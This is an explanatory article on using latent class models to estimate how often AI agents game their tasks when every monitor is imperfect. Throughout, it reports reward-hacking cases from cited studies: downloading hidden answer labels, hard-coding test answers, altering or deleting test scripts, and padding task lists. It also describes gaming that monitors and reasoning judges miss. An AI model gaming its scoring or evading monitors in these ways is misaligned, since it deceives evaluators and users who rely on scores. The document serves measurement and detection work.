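# Latent class models for estimating how often AI agents game their tasks when no run has a certain label

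## What the method estimates, and why flag rates are not enough

A latent class model is a statistical model for cases that fall into a few categories nobody observes directly. Epidemiologists use such models to estimate how common a disease is when every available test for it is sometimes wrong. Evaluators of AI agents face a similar problem. These agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling tools, and some get high scores by exploiting the way a task is scored. Evaluators want to know how often this happens, but their detection methods are unreliable.

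A *run* is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, including its actions, outputs and any written reasoning. *Gaming* means getting a high score by exploiting how the task is scored instead of doing what its author intended. Much of the literature calls this "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 3, in which the agent had to work out which noisy billing records belonged to the same customer. In one run, the agent found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answer labels and rewrote them in the required format. The run passed ten automatic tests and earned the full reward. In another run, the agent matched the records using the data in them and earned the same reward, so the score cannot distinguish the two runs.

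Evaluators therefore use *monitors*. A monitor is any procedure that flags or does not flag a run as gamed. It may be a language model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict (an "LLM judge"), a held-out test, a rule applied to the logs, or a human reviewer. Any monitor can miss gamed runs and flag clean ones, and a few symbols describe how often:

- π, the *prevalence*, is the share of runs in a group that are truly gamed.
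- Se, the *sensitivity*, is the probability that the monitor flags a gamed run.
- Sp, the *specificity*, is the probability that the monitor does not flag a clean run. The false-alarm rate is f = 1 − Sp.
- J = Se + Sp − 1 is how much more often the monitor flags gamed runs than clean ones. Statisticians call it Youden's index.

A perfect monitor has J = 1, and one that flags at random has J = 0. J is negative when a monitor flags a larger share of the clean runs than of the gamed ones. This happened when Zheng and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of 40 runs without the records kept by the surrounding infrastructure. The model flagged 35% of the gamed runs and 62.5% of the clean ones, so J was 0.35 − 0.625, or about −0.28.

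### The flag rate

The number that an evaluation most easily produces is the flag rate μ, the share of all runs that a monitor flags. Flags come from gamed runs that the monitor catches and from clean runs that it wrongly accuses:

μ = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

In an invented set of 1,000 runs, 100 are gamed (a prevalence of 10%), and the monitor has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95. It flags 80 of the gamed runs and 45 of the 900 clean ones. The flag rate is therefore 12.5%, and 45 of the 125 flags (36%) are false alarms.

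The flag rate of 12.5% happens to be close to the true 10% because 20 misses partly cancel 45 false alarms. If only 2% of runs were gamed, the same monitor would flag 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. If half were gamed, it would flag 42.5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the prevalence at which the bias changes sign, which in the present notation is f/(f + 1 − Se), or 20% for this monitor. The flag rate is too high below that prevalence and too low above it.

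Flag rates also distort comparisons between agents. The equation rearranges to μ = f + J·π, and *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that a judge therefore shrinks every true difference in prevalence to J times its size. Two agents that game 10% and 30% of their runs would have flag rates of 12.5% and 27.5%, a gap of 15 points instead of 20. Their order is preserved because the example assumes that the monitor has the same error rates on both agents, which may not hold in practice. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three judges that decided whether web agents had succeeded at their tasks. The judges recognized 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Such judges would make an agent that takes longer routes look worse than it is.

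Real monitors of gaming can give quite different flag rates on the same runs. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in small machine-learning tasks and had two LLM judges read 1,258 runs. In one family of tasks, the data were pure noise, so no honest method could beat a coin flip. One judge flagged 11.7% of the 420 runs in that family, and the other flagged 21.0%. Prasad and colleagues reported the average, about 16%. But averaging the flag rates only averages the judges' false-alarm rates and slopes; it does not correct for them. If both judges are too lenient, or both too harsh, the true prevalence lies outside the range between their flag rates.

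### Correcting the flag rate when the error rates are known

If an evaluator knows Se and Sp, the equation can simply be solved for π:

π = (μ + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). In the invented example, it gives the true rate, (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.10.

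The prevalence estimate depends heavily on the specificity. An evaluator who assumed that Sp was 0.90 instead of 0.95 would compute a prevalence of 3.6%, and one who assumed 0.87 would get a negative number. When gaming is rare, nearly all runs are clean, so a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate affects nearly all the data.

The error rates have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a calibration set: runs with both the monitor's verdict and a trusted label. Suppose that it contains m₁ gamed and m₀ clean runs, and that n further runs have only the monitor's verdict. The approximate variance of the corrected estimate, as Lee and colleagues derive it, is

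[μ(1 − μ)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

With the example's 1,000 runs and another 200 labelled runs, 20 of which were gamed, the standard error is about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. More than half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, which running the agent more often does not reduce.

### Why trusted labels may be missing

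Labelling runs by hand takes time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes checking each agent run for fabricated information. At ten minutes per run, one reviewer would need about 33 hours to label 200 runs, and about 167 hours to label the 1,000 or so needed to find 100 gamed runs at a prevalence of 10%. Having three people review every run, as Zheng and colleagues did, would triple those hours. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that it began using LLM monitors before it had any ground-truth data to validate them. It then built MALT, a manually reviewed collection of transcripts, to provide that data.

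Reviewing only the flagged runs takes less work. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of gaming in programming tasks, did this and counted unflagged runs as clean. Such a review finds false alarms but not the gamed runs that every monitor missed. The resulting prevalence is therefore a lower bound, as *EvilGenie* acknowledges, and any sensitivity computed from these labels is too high.

Human labels also contain errors. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that three experts labelled 2,156 episodes with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high for this kind of work, but the experts still disagreed on some cases. Part of the problem is that definitions vary. Zheng and colleagues found that benchmarks differ on whether a failed attempt at an exploit counts. The BAITBENCH team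 compared its judges with human labels on 25 deliberately difficult runs. Each judge matched the human on 19, but the comparison doesn't show whether the judge or the human was wrong on the other six.

When the reviewer's labels contain errors, a monitor's measured sensitivity is only its rate of agreement with the reviewer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about LLM judges in general. If the reviewer in the invented example misses one gamed run in ten and wrongly labels one clean run in fifty as gamed, and these errors are unrelated to the monitor's, then the monitor's true sensitivity of 0.80 is measured as 0.675. With the monitor's measured error rates as inputs, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 10.8%, which is the share of runs the reviewer would have called gamed.

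Some gaming also leaves little for a reviewer to find. In the billing task, the file of customer clusters held no record of how the agent had produced it. *Hodoscope* (2026) reports a previously unknown leak in the programming benchmark Commit0. Agents recovered the reference code from the version history, which inflated the scores of five models. A reviewer looking for familiar tricks could easily have marked those runs as clean.

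### What agreement between monitors reveals

Without a gold standard (a labelling method treated as error-free), we can't tell from a flag rate alone how often agents game their tasks, because different combinations of gaming rate and monitor error rates can produce the same flag rate. Each row of the table below shows a combination that produces a flag rate of 12.5%. For the last column, we assume that a second monitor with the same error rates reads the same runs, and that the two monitors' verdicts are conditionally independent. This means that once we know whether a run was gamed, knowing one monitor's verdict doesn't help us predict the other's.

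| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are false alarms | Runs flagged by both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 78% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 36% | 6.6% |
| 19.5% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 6% | 7.0% |

Two monitors that flagged runs at random would both flag only 1.6% of them. The actual overlap is larger because some runs really are gamed, and both monitors are more likely to flag those runs. How much larger depends on how common gaming is and how well the monitors detect it, so the pattern of agreement and disagreement provides information about error rates that neither flag rate does. A latent class model uses this information by treating the true status of each run, gamed or clean, as an unobserved category (the *latent class*). It looks for the prevalence of gaming and the error rates that make the observed combinations of flags most probable. It also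 assigns each run a probability of being gamed.

The last two rows of the table also show a limit of the method. Their prevalence differs by a factor of two, but their joint flag rates differ by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to detect with a few hundred runs. Adding more monitors helps, as does adding a second group of runs with a different prevalence.

Monitors can agree because they make the same mistakes, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that they are accurate. *Incident-Arena* (2026) compares four judges of gaming on 2,272 shared runs and says its agreement figures are not evidence that any judge is more accurate than another. A latent class model can estimate accuracy from agreement only by adding an assumption about how the errors of different monitors are related, and the quality of its estimates depends on that assumption.

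### Where the method comes from and how far it has reached

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene set out the approach in 1979 for cases where clinicians record different answers about the same patient and nobody knows the true one. In *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough if investigators apply them in two populations with different prevalences. Bayesian versions, which combine the data with a prior distribution for each unknown quantity, followed in the 1990s.

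Latent class models have been used well beyond medicine. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an application to 411 American burglary and car-theft trials, with the judge's and the jury's verdicts as the two tests. The fitted model estimated that juries acquitted about 19% of guilty defendants, but nobody could check that figure. When estimates could be checked, they were sometimes poor. For three hearing tests on 666 people, a latent class model put the prevalence of impairment at 54%, against 42% by the gold standard, and overstated the accuracy of all three tests.

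Researchers have recently applied the same models to LLM judges. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, fit them to repeated verdicts by the same judge, whose errors were strongly correlated. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits the Dawid-Skene model to a panel of judges without labels and uses it to identify the verdicts most likely to be wrong. *SALUS* (2026) estimates the accuracy of many noisy checks from their agreement to find faulty answers in a database-query benchmark. The work of Ameur and colleagues is closest to the present problem. They derive a three-judge model for the rate at which agents succeed at their tasks, but they consider it the weaker option and recommend a random human audit wherever there is a budget for one.

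As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a latent class model fitted to data on gaming itself. Studies with several monitors have summarised their verdicts more simply. *Detecting Proxy Gaming*, for instance, flagged an episode in its larger data set when at least three of six detectors agreed. This rule counts a poor detector as heavily as a good one and doesn't estimate the errors of either. Prasad and colleagues added a third judge as a robustness check. It flagged 59.5% of the 1,258 runs, against an average of 57.1% for the first two, and agreed with each of them on more than 93%. A latent class model can use data of this kind, with three verdicts on each run and seven agents whose flag rates visibly differ. It is doubtful that the judges' errors are independent enough for the simplest version of the model, because the two original judges worked from the same packaged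 evidence and the same instructions.

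## Deciding what counts as gaming and which monitors to run

The data for a latent class model are a table of verdicts, with one row for each run and one column for each monitor. The table does not include the evaluator's definition of gaming. The model divides the runs into two classes within which the verdicts are conditionally independent, and the evaluator labels the class that is flagged more often "gamed". If every monitor reacted to edited test files, that class would contain the runs with edited test files, including those where the agent was tidying up after honest work, so the estimated prevalence of gaming would be the prevalence of such edits.

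Pepe and Janes (2005) put this objection first in their list of criticisms in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*. They argue that the method estimates how accurately a test detects a disease that nobody has defined clinically, so the accuracy is not well defined. Their example is the set of hearing tests for which the model overestimated prevalence. All three tests were positive for 207 people, and the fitted model gave each of them a 99% probability of impairment, but by the gold standard only 63% were impaired. For the 162 people with three negative results, the model's probability was under 1% and the true share was 23%. Pepe and Janes trace the discrepancy to errors that the tests shared. Whatever the cause, the class on which the tests agreed matched actual hearing impairment poorly.

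The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), calls for a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of how the test results arise before anyone interprets such estimates. In *All that glitters is not gold* (2024), Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues turn this requirement into a design procedure. They accept that the choice of tests implicitly sets the case definition, so they advise investigators to draw a causal diagram that runs from the condition they care about, through the intermediate states, to each test result. The latent class will roughly mean the last state in the diagram that is a common cause of all the test results.

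Their example is intestinal roundworm. If the only tests are two egg counts on the same stool sample, the class means "eggs in this sample", which is much narrower than infection. An antibody test stays positive after the worms have gone, so adding one widens the class to include past infections. Dropping the antibody test loses data but brings the class closer to the target.

The same diagram works for gaming. An agent that exploits the scoring may leave evidence in its commands, its submitted files, its written reasoning and its results on tests it never saw. Ordinary bugs also cause failures on unseen tests, so a model fitted only to two sets of held-out tests would find a class that means "code that does not generalise". With two judges that read only the submitted file, the class would mean "code that looks suspicious". Few things other than gaming would trigger a log rule, a judge of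 reasoning and a held-out test together, which is a good reason to combine monitors that use different evidence.

The written definition should mention that evidence. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of a bacterial infection in Indian cattle and buffaloes, used two tests for bacterial DNA and one for antibodies. It counted an animal as infected if, at any time in its life, the bacterium had entered it and persisted long enough to produce a detectable immune response. A similar definition for agents might be "The agent raised its score by some means other than progress on the task, and its commands, files or reasoning show how." Building monitors to this definition narrows the gap between the latent class and the concept of gaming, but doesn't close it, because the fitted model can't show whether the monitors match the definition.

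### Testing the definition on hard cases

An agent that fails honestly can still get an inflated score. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task around this problem in which an agent must reconcile customer orders with delivery records. Its visible score is the share of orders on its submitted list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without the required evidence. In a demonstration with six orders, three scripted runs each scored 100% with only three orders correct. The first worked on all six and made mistakes, the second marked three untouched orders complete, and the third deleted three orders from the list.

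To tell such runs apart, Kezendirane's labelling program replays the recorded actions in a fresh copy of the task and notes each use of either trick. It then undoes the trick in the final state and recomputes the score. In the demonstration, the honest run still scores 100% and the other two fall to 50%. A run counts as successful exploitation only if undoing the trick lowers its score. The procedure requires a task simple enough to replay and tricks that the evaluator has already listed. It can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from confusion.

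Heuristics that happen to pass the tests are harder to classify. *EvilGenie* describes programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed answer for large ones. On 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded test answers in 2.1% of its submissions and relied on a heuristic in 20.7%. Three of the heuristic programs passed every visible and held-out test. *EvilGenie* puts heuristics in a separate category of misaligned behaviour. An evaluator who counted them as gaming would report a rate of 23% instead of 2%, a bigger change than most corrections for monitor error would make.

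Broken tests also make it harder to decide what counts as gaming. Nine further problems in *EvilGenie* had tests that rejected some correct answers or violated the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. A user may even want an agent to change a faulty test so that it accepts all correct answers.

The definition of gaming used here requires a high score, so an attempt that fails to raise the score does not count. A judge that reads the log will probably flag it anyway. Kezendirane counts attempts as positives, because monitors are meant to flag them, and reports successful exploitation separately. *Incident-Arena* separates attempts from exploits by a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Four judges flagged 15%, 20%, 28% and 68% of the same runs at the attempt cutoff of 0.3, and none flagged more than 3.2% at the exploit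 cutoff of 0.85.

The evaluator can decide these cases either way, but should write down the decision, with an example of each case, before drafting any judge's prompt. Every judge's prompt and all instructions to human reviewers should then include this text. If one monitor counts failed attempts and another does not, the latent class model will count their disagreement as error.

### How closely monitors follow a definition

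Kezendirane's main experiment shows how much the monitors' behaviour can depart from a clear definition. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produced 60 runs, including 14 exploit attempts (12 of them successful), 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two runs, in which the agent only tried a third trick and failed.

Three language models monitored these runs under two prompts. One prompt listed the two known tricks as the only actions that counted as manipulation. The other defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. The last row of the table shows results for a simple program that checks the log for the two tricks. J is calculated with all honest runs counted as clean.

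| Monitor | Definition in the prompt | Attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | listed tricks | 2/14 | 4/35 | 0/9 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | effect on score | 0/14 | 0/35 | 0/9 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | listed tricks | 13/14 | 20/35 | 4/9 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | effect on score | 4/14 | 0/35 | 0/8 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | listed tricks | 6/14 | 1/35 | 0/9 | 0.41 |
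| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | effect on score | 9/14 | 1/35 | 0/9 | 0.62 |
| Log rule | – | 14/14 | 1/35 | 0/9 | 0.98 |

The log rule does so well because it encodes the same two tricks as the labels. The other figures are imprecise because there are only 14 attempts. For example, the 95% interval for Gemini's 9 out of 14 is 39% to 84%. But the prompt has a large effect on the 8B model. In a latent class model, one language model with two prompts counts as two monitors, so the evaluator should fix the model version, prompt and cutoff before collecting verdicts.

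Giving the monitors more evidence did not reliably help either. For the figures above, they received the full log and a summary of relevant state changes. Without the summary, the 8B model given the listed tricks flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20, and Gemini with the effect-based prompt caught 11 attempts instead of 9.

Kezendirane also tested a trick that no prompt named, in which the agent adds orders that the task does not require and completes them. This raises the share of listed orders that are complete. Gemini flagged none of the 25 scripted runs of this trick under any prompt, and it had flagged none of five in an earlier test. Its explanations mentioned the extra orders in 82 of 100 cases, but it classified the runs as incomplete work, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The log rule also flagged none of the 25 runs.

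The 8B model, which read the log without the summary, flagged all 25 padded runs and none of 25 honest runs with as many unfinished orders. Each of its explanations incorrectly stated that the agent had removed required orders. If an evaluator combined these three monitors in a latent class model, that model would most likely place the padded runs in the clean class and treat the 8B model's flags as false alarms, because the other two monitors agree with each other.

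### Gaming that the verdicts cannot reveal

The padded runs are a mild case, since one monitor did react to them. Suppose now that the invented set of 1,000 runs contains the 100 gamed runs from before and another 30 that are gamed in a way no monitor can detect. Each monitor flags those 30 only as often as it flags clean runs. For any pattern of verdicts y,

P(y) = 0.10·P(y | detectably gamed) + 0.03·P(y | clean) + 0.87·P(y | clean)

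= 0.10·P(y | detectably gamed) + 0.90·P(y | clean)

The second line is exactly what a set with 10% gamed and 90% clean runs would produce. The model therefore fits the data perfectly but estimates 10% when the truth is 13%, and collecting more runs only narrows the interval around 10%. The model estimates specificity correctly but overestimates sensitivity. It gives 0.80 for the monitor in the example, but the true value is about 0.63, because the monitor catches 80 of the detectable gamed runs and about 1.5 of the others, out of 130 in total.

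Adding one better monitor is not enough to reveal the hidden gaming. Suppose the new monitor catches 80% of gamed runs of both kinds and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The older monitors flag the 30 hidden runs at the same rates as clean runs, so the new monitor's flags on those runs are unrelated to theirs. The model therefore treats the extra flags as false alarms. Its prevalence estimate stays at 10% and it still fits perfectly, but it puts the new monitor's false-alarm rate at 7.5% instead of 5%. If two monitors can detect the hidden gaming, they tend to flag the same hidden runs, and this overlap provides some evidence of the gaming. The estimate is therefore best read as the prevalence of gaming that at least two of the monitors can detect.

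### Comparing monitors by the evidence they use

This makes the choice of evidence more important than the number of monitors. Denwood and colleagues note that two tests which agree almost perfectly provide no more information than one of them. The main options for agent runs have different weaknesses:

| Monitor | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | honest bugs, slow code | heuristics that generalise far enough |
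| Rules for file edits | harmless clean-up | hard-coded answers, unlisted tricks |
| Judges of actions or submitted code | clumsy honest work | unfamiliar tricks, gaps in the log |
| Judges of written reasoning | errors in honest reasoning | shortcuts the reasoning omits |
| Truncated-reasoning tests | easy tasks | tricks that need long reasoning |
| Searches across runs | depends on the search | isolated or disguised cases |

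*EvilGenie* compares held-out tests, a file-edit rule and LLM judges on 154 programming problems. It withheld 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. On review, seven were gamed, three were heuristics, and four were honest programs that each failed only one held-out test, because they ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Held-out tests miss both the heuristics that passed everything and agents that game badly. Claude Code hard-coded answers on three of the sound problems, and at least two of those submissions failed even the visible tests.

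The file-edit rule flags any change to the test files. It caught one case, in which Google's Gemini CLI altered the test script although its submitted program was correct. It also flagged five or six runs (the paper gives both counts) in which Gemini deleted the script after a correct solution had passed. *EvilGenie* classifies these deletions as misaligned behaviour but not gaming.

The LLM judges did better. They read the problem and the submitted code for 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were gamed. GPT-5 missed two gamed runs and wrongly flagged three clean ones, while the much older GPT-3.5 missed six and wrongly flagged two. Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with an incorrect test case, and the judge could not see the test cases. These counts make every method look more accurate than it is, because the reviewers examined only 27 problems closely and mostly counted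 unflagged runs as clean. *EvilGenie* also warns that contest problems are probably easy to judge, and cites worse results for LLM judges on larger codebases.

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can catch it when it states its plan to game the task, but the reasoning may leave out the shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems where the prompt contained the answer disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy it while writing out plausible solutions. When the loophole was instead a checker that accepted any negative number, models worked through the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end.

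Their alternative, called TRACE, measures how much of its reasoning the model needed to earn the reward. The evaluator cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer each time, and records the average reward. A model that solves the problem usually earns the reward only near the end, whereas one that copies the answer can earn it almost at once. The run's score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. Wang and colleagues flag a run if its score exceeds the same model's average score before training.

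The results for TRACE are F1 scores, which combine the share of gamed runs caught with the share of flags that are correct and have a maximum of 1. In one mathematics experiment, TRACE scored close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter judge that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. In the corresponding programming experiment, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter judge scored below 0.1. Because TRACE doesn't depend on whether the text looks honest, its errors may overlap less with the judges' errors, which is valuable in a latent class model.

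However, TRACE works only if the evaluator can interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer. The experiments covered only single answers to mathematics and programming problems, not long sequences of tool calls. One of the trained models gamed its task without writing any reasoning, so Wang and colleagues could not score it. The threshold also depends on the model not having gamed its tasks before training. If it already copied answers then, the baseline is too high and TRACE misses more gaming.

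Some evidence of gaming only emerges when runs are compared. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* (Stein, Brown and colleagues) presents Meerkat, a tool that groups similar runs and has an LLM agent search through the groups. Among 464 successful runs on CyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Meerkat found 16 that were gamed (3.4%), about four times as many as earlier audits found. The improvement was smaller on an artificial collection where judges that assess one run at a time already performed well.

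Meerkat also examined the top submission on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. Its developers had given the agent instruction files that contained the exact answers to two tasks. When Stein and colleagues replaced the results of runs that referred to these files with those of the next-best submission using the same model, the top submission's pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and its rank fell from first to fourteenth. An evaluator has to specify whether gaming includes an agent's use of an answer that its own developer planted.

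A latent class model treats runs as separate observations, so a monitor that searches across runs needs extra care. Whether Meerkat flags a run can depend on which other runs are in the collection. The evaluator should at least fix the collections in advance and apply one cutoff to every run's score, including runs that failed their tasks.

### Recording the verdicts

The evaluator should apply every monitor to every run. *EvilGenie* suggests using held-out tests as a cheap filter and sending only the runs they flag to an LLM judge. That makes sense for finding examples of gaming, but not for estimating prevalence, because it removes the runs that only the judge would have flagged, which are the main evidence about what the tests miss.

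The evaluator should also record how many runs produced each pattern of verdicts. With two monitors like the one in the invented example, the expected counts are 66 runs flagged by both, 59 by the first alone, 59 by the second alone and 816 by neither. Three monitors give eight counts and four give sixteen. Flag rates and pairwise agreement can't replace these counts because they don't determine how often three or more monitors flagged the same run. *Incident-Arena* tabulates only those summaries for its four judges, so a reader can't fit a latent class model to their verdicts. Each row of the data should also identify the agent, task and score so that later analyses can group runs by them.

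Runs that failed their tasks belong in the table too. An evaluator who counts gaming attempts would miss some without these runs, as the hard-coded programs in *EvilGenie* show. Even if only successful gaming counts, excluding failed runs changes which prevalence is estimated. If 400 of the 1,000 invented runs passed, including all 100 gamed ones, the prevalence would be 25% among passing runs and 10% among all runs. Both numbers are meaningful, and an evaluator with the complete table can calculate either.

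Analysts should set the rules for unclear verdicts and refusals before running the first monitor, because judges can refuse often. Of the 3,000 runs in *Incident-Arena*, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to judge 696 and Claude Opus 5 refused 138, while Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. Only 2,272 runs had a verdict from all four judges.

Dropping the incomplete rows is safe only if refusals are unrelated to gaming, which is doubtful because a gamed run may resemble a cyberattack. If a judge refuses half of the 100 gamed runs in the invented example and a fifth of the 900 clean ones, it refuses 230 of the 1,000 runs, close to the rate for Opus 5.5. The remaining 770 runs include 50 gamed ones, so the prevalence appears to be 6.5% instead of 10%, even if no monitor makes an error.

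The evaluator can instead count a refusal as "not flagged", which lowers the monitor's sensitivity but keeps every run. The evaluator can also give refusals their own category, with separate probabilities for gamed and clean runs. Leaving the verdict blank and using the run's other verdicts also works if refusal is unrelated to gaming among runs with the same other verdicts. "Unclear" verdicts and outputs in an invalid format need the same decision. Kezendirane specified in advance to exclude invalid outputs, so one row of the table above has eight honest successes instead of nine.

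## What two or three monitors can reveal in a single group of runs

A complete table of verdicts reduces to one count for each pattern of flags, and a latent class model makes all its estimates from those counts. How much the counts determine depends on the number of monitors. In an invented set of 10,000 runs, agents gamed 1,000, so π = 0.10, and three monitors read every run. Monitor A, the one from the earlier examples, has Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.95 and might be a language model that judges the transcript. Monitor B, perhaps a held-out test, has Se = 0.60 and Sp = 0.90. Monitor C, perhaps a log rule, has Se = 0.50 and Sp = 0.98. Their verdicts are conditionally independent.

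The table below gives the expected number of runs with each pattern, where + means a flag. An evaluator would see only the column of totals.

| A B C | Gamed runs | Clean runs | Total | Share gamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 240 | 0.9 | 240.9 | 99.6% |
| + + − | 240 | 44.1 | 284.1 | 84.5% |
| + − + | 160 | 8.1 | 168.1 | 95.2% |
| + − − | 160 | 396.9 | 556.9 | 28.7% |
| − + + | 60 | 17.1 | 77.1 | 77.8% |
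| − + − | 60 | 837.9 | 897.9 | 6.7% |
| − − + | 40 | 153.9 | 193.9 | 20.6% |
| − − − | 40 | 7,541.1 | 7,581.1 | 0.5% |

A simple way to combine the monitors is to count a run as gamed when at least two of them flag it. This majority vote counts 770 runs, or 7.7%, missing 300 gamed runs and including 70 clean ones. Counting every run with at least one flag gives 24.2%, and requiring three flags gives 2.4%. You can't tell from the votes alone which threshold comes closest to the true rate.

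### The likelihood and the counting rule

A latent class model replaces the vote with a formula for the probability of each pattern. Write yⱼ = 1 if monitor j flags a run and yⱼ = 0 if it does not. Under conditional independence, the probabilities of the separate verdicts multiply within each class, so

P(y) = π · ∏ⱼ Seⱼ^(yⱼ) (1 − Seⱼ)^(1 − yⱼ) + (1 − π) · ∏ⱼ (1 − Spⱼ)^(yⱼ) Spⱼ^(1 − yⱼ)

The exponents only select the factor that matches each monitor's result, such as Seⱼ for a flag on a gamed run or 1 − Seⱼ for a miss. For runs that A and B flag but C does not, the formula gives 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.02841, which corresponds to the 284.1 runs in the table.

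If n(y) runs show pattern y, the likelihood of the data set is the product of P(y)^n(y) over all patterns. Maximum likelihood fitting finds the prevalence and error rates that maximize this product. Those estimates determine the share of gamed runs in each pattern, shown in the last column of the table. A flag from C alone is stronger evidence of gaming than a flag from B alone, even though C has the lower sensitivity, because C rarely flags a clean run.

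The best-fitting values are useful only if they are the only ones. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it at a single value. A first check is to count. With k monitors there are 2^k patterns, whose probabilities must add up to 1, so the data supply 2^k − 1 free probabilities. The model has 2k + 1 unknowns: two error rates for each monitor and the prevalence. Speybroeck, Praet and colleagues (2011), in *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence*, tabulated this comparison for medical tests:

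| Monitors | Free probabilities | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns if errors may be related in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 31 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 63 |

The number of unknowns in the last column always exceeds the number of free probabilities, however many monitors there are. So unless we restrict how errors are related, a panel of LLM judges gives only a range for the prevalence, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains. If errors are independent, two monitors give two fewer equations than unknowns, and three give equal numbers of each.

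### What two monitors leave open

If the evaluator has only A and B, the eight patterns merge into four: both monitors flag 525 runs, A alone flags 725, B alone flags 975, and neither flags 7,775.

To see what these counts determine, let D be 1 for a gamed run and 0 for a clean one. Monitor A flags a run with probability fA + JA·D, so its flag rate is μA = fA + πJA, as before. The same holds for B. The overlap between the monitors supplies a third equation. Let cAB be the covariance of their flags, which is the share of runs that both flag minus the share that both would flag if their verdicts were unrelated:

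cAB = 0.0525 − 0.125 × 0.15 = 0.03375

Under conditional independence, the flags can vary together only because both depend on D, whose variance is π(1 − π). So cAB = π(1 − π)JA·JB. Since μA − fA = πJA and μB − fB = πJB, dividing the product of these two by the covariance removes both J's:

π/(1 − π) = (μA − fA)(μB − fB)/cAB

The evaluator knows μA, μB and cAB, but not the two false-alarm rates. Each admissible pair of guesses for those rates gives a prevalence and two sensitivities with which the model reproduces all four counts exactly.

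The estimated prevalence is highest if we assume that neither monitor ever flags a clean run. The right-hand side is then 0.125 × 0.15/0.03375 = 0.556, which gives a prevalence of 35.7%. Ecologists use this calculation, known as capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If A flagged 1,250 gamed runs and B flagged 1,500, with 525 in common, the total number of gamed runs would be 1,250 × 1,500/525, or about 3,571. The method works for animals because every trapped animal belongs to the population being counted. A monitor, however, can flag clean runs, and here most of the flags on which A and B disagree are false alarms.

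The smallest prevalence comes from the opposite assumption, that neither monitor misses a gamed run. The same algebra with the sensitivities in place of the false-alarm rates gives

(1 − π)/π = (SeA − μA)(SeB − μB)/cAB

and setting both sensitivities to 1 yields a prevalence of 4.3%. Every value between the two extremes also fits, provided that both monitors flag gamed runs more often than clean ones. Four of the solutions are:

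| Prevalence | Se of A | Sp of A | Se of B | Sp of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1 | 0.915 | 1 | 0.889 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.525 | 0.975 | 0.4875 | 0.934 |
| 35.7% | 0.35 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |

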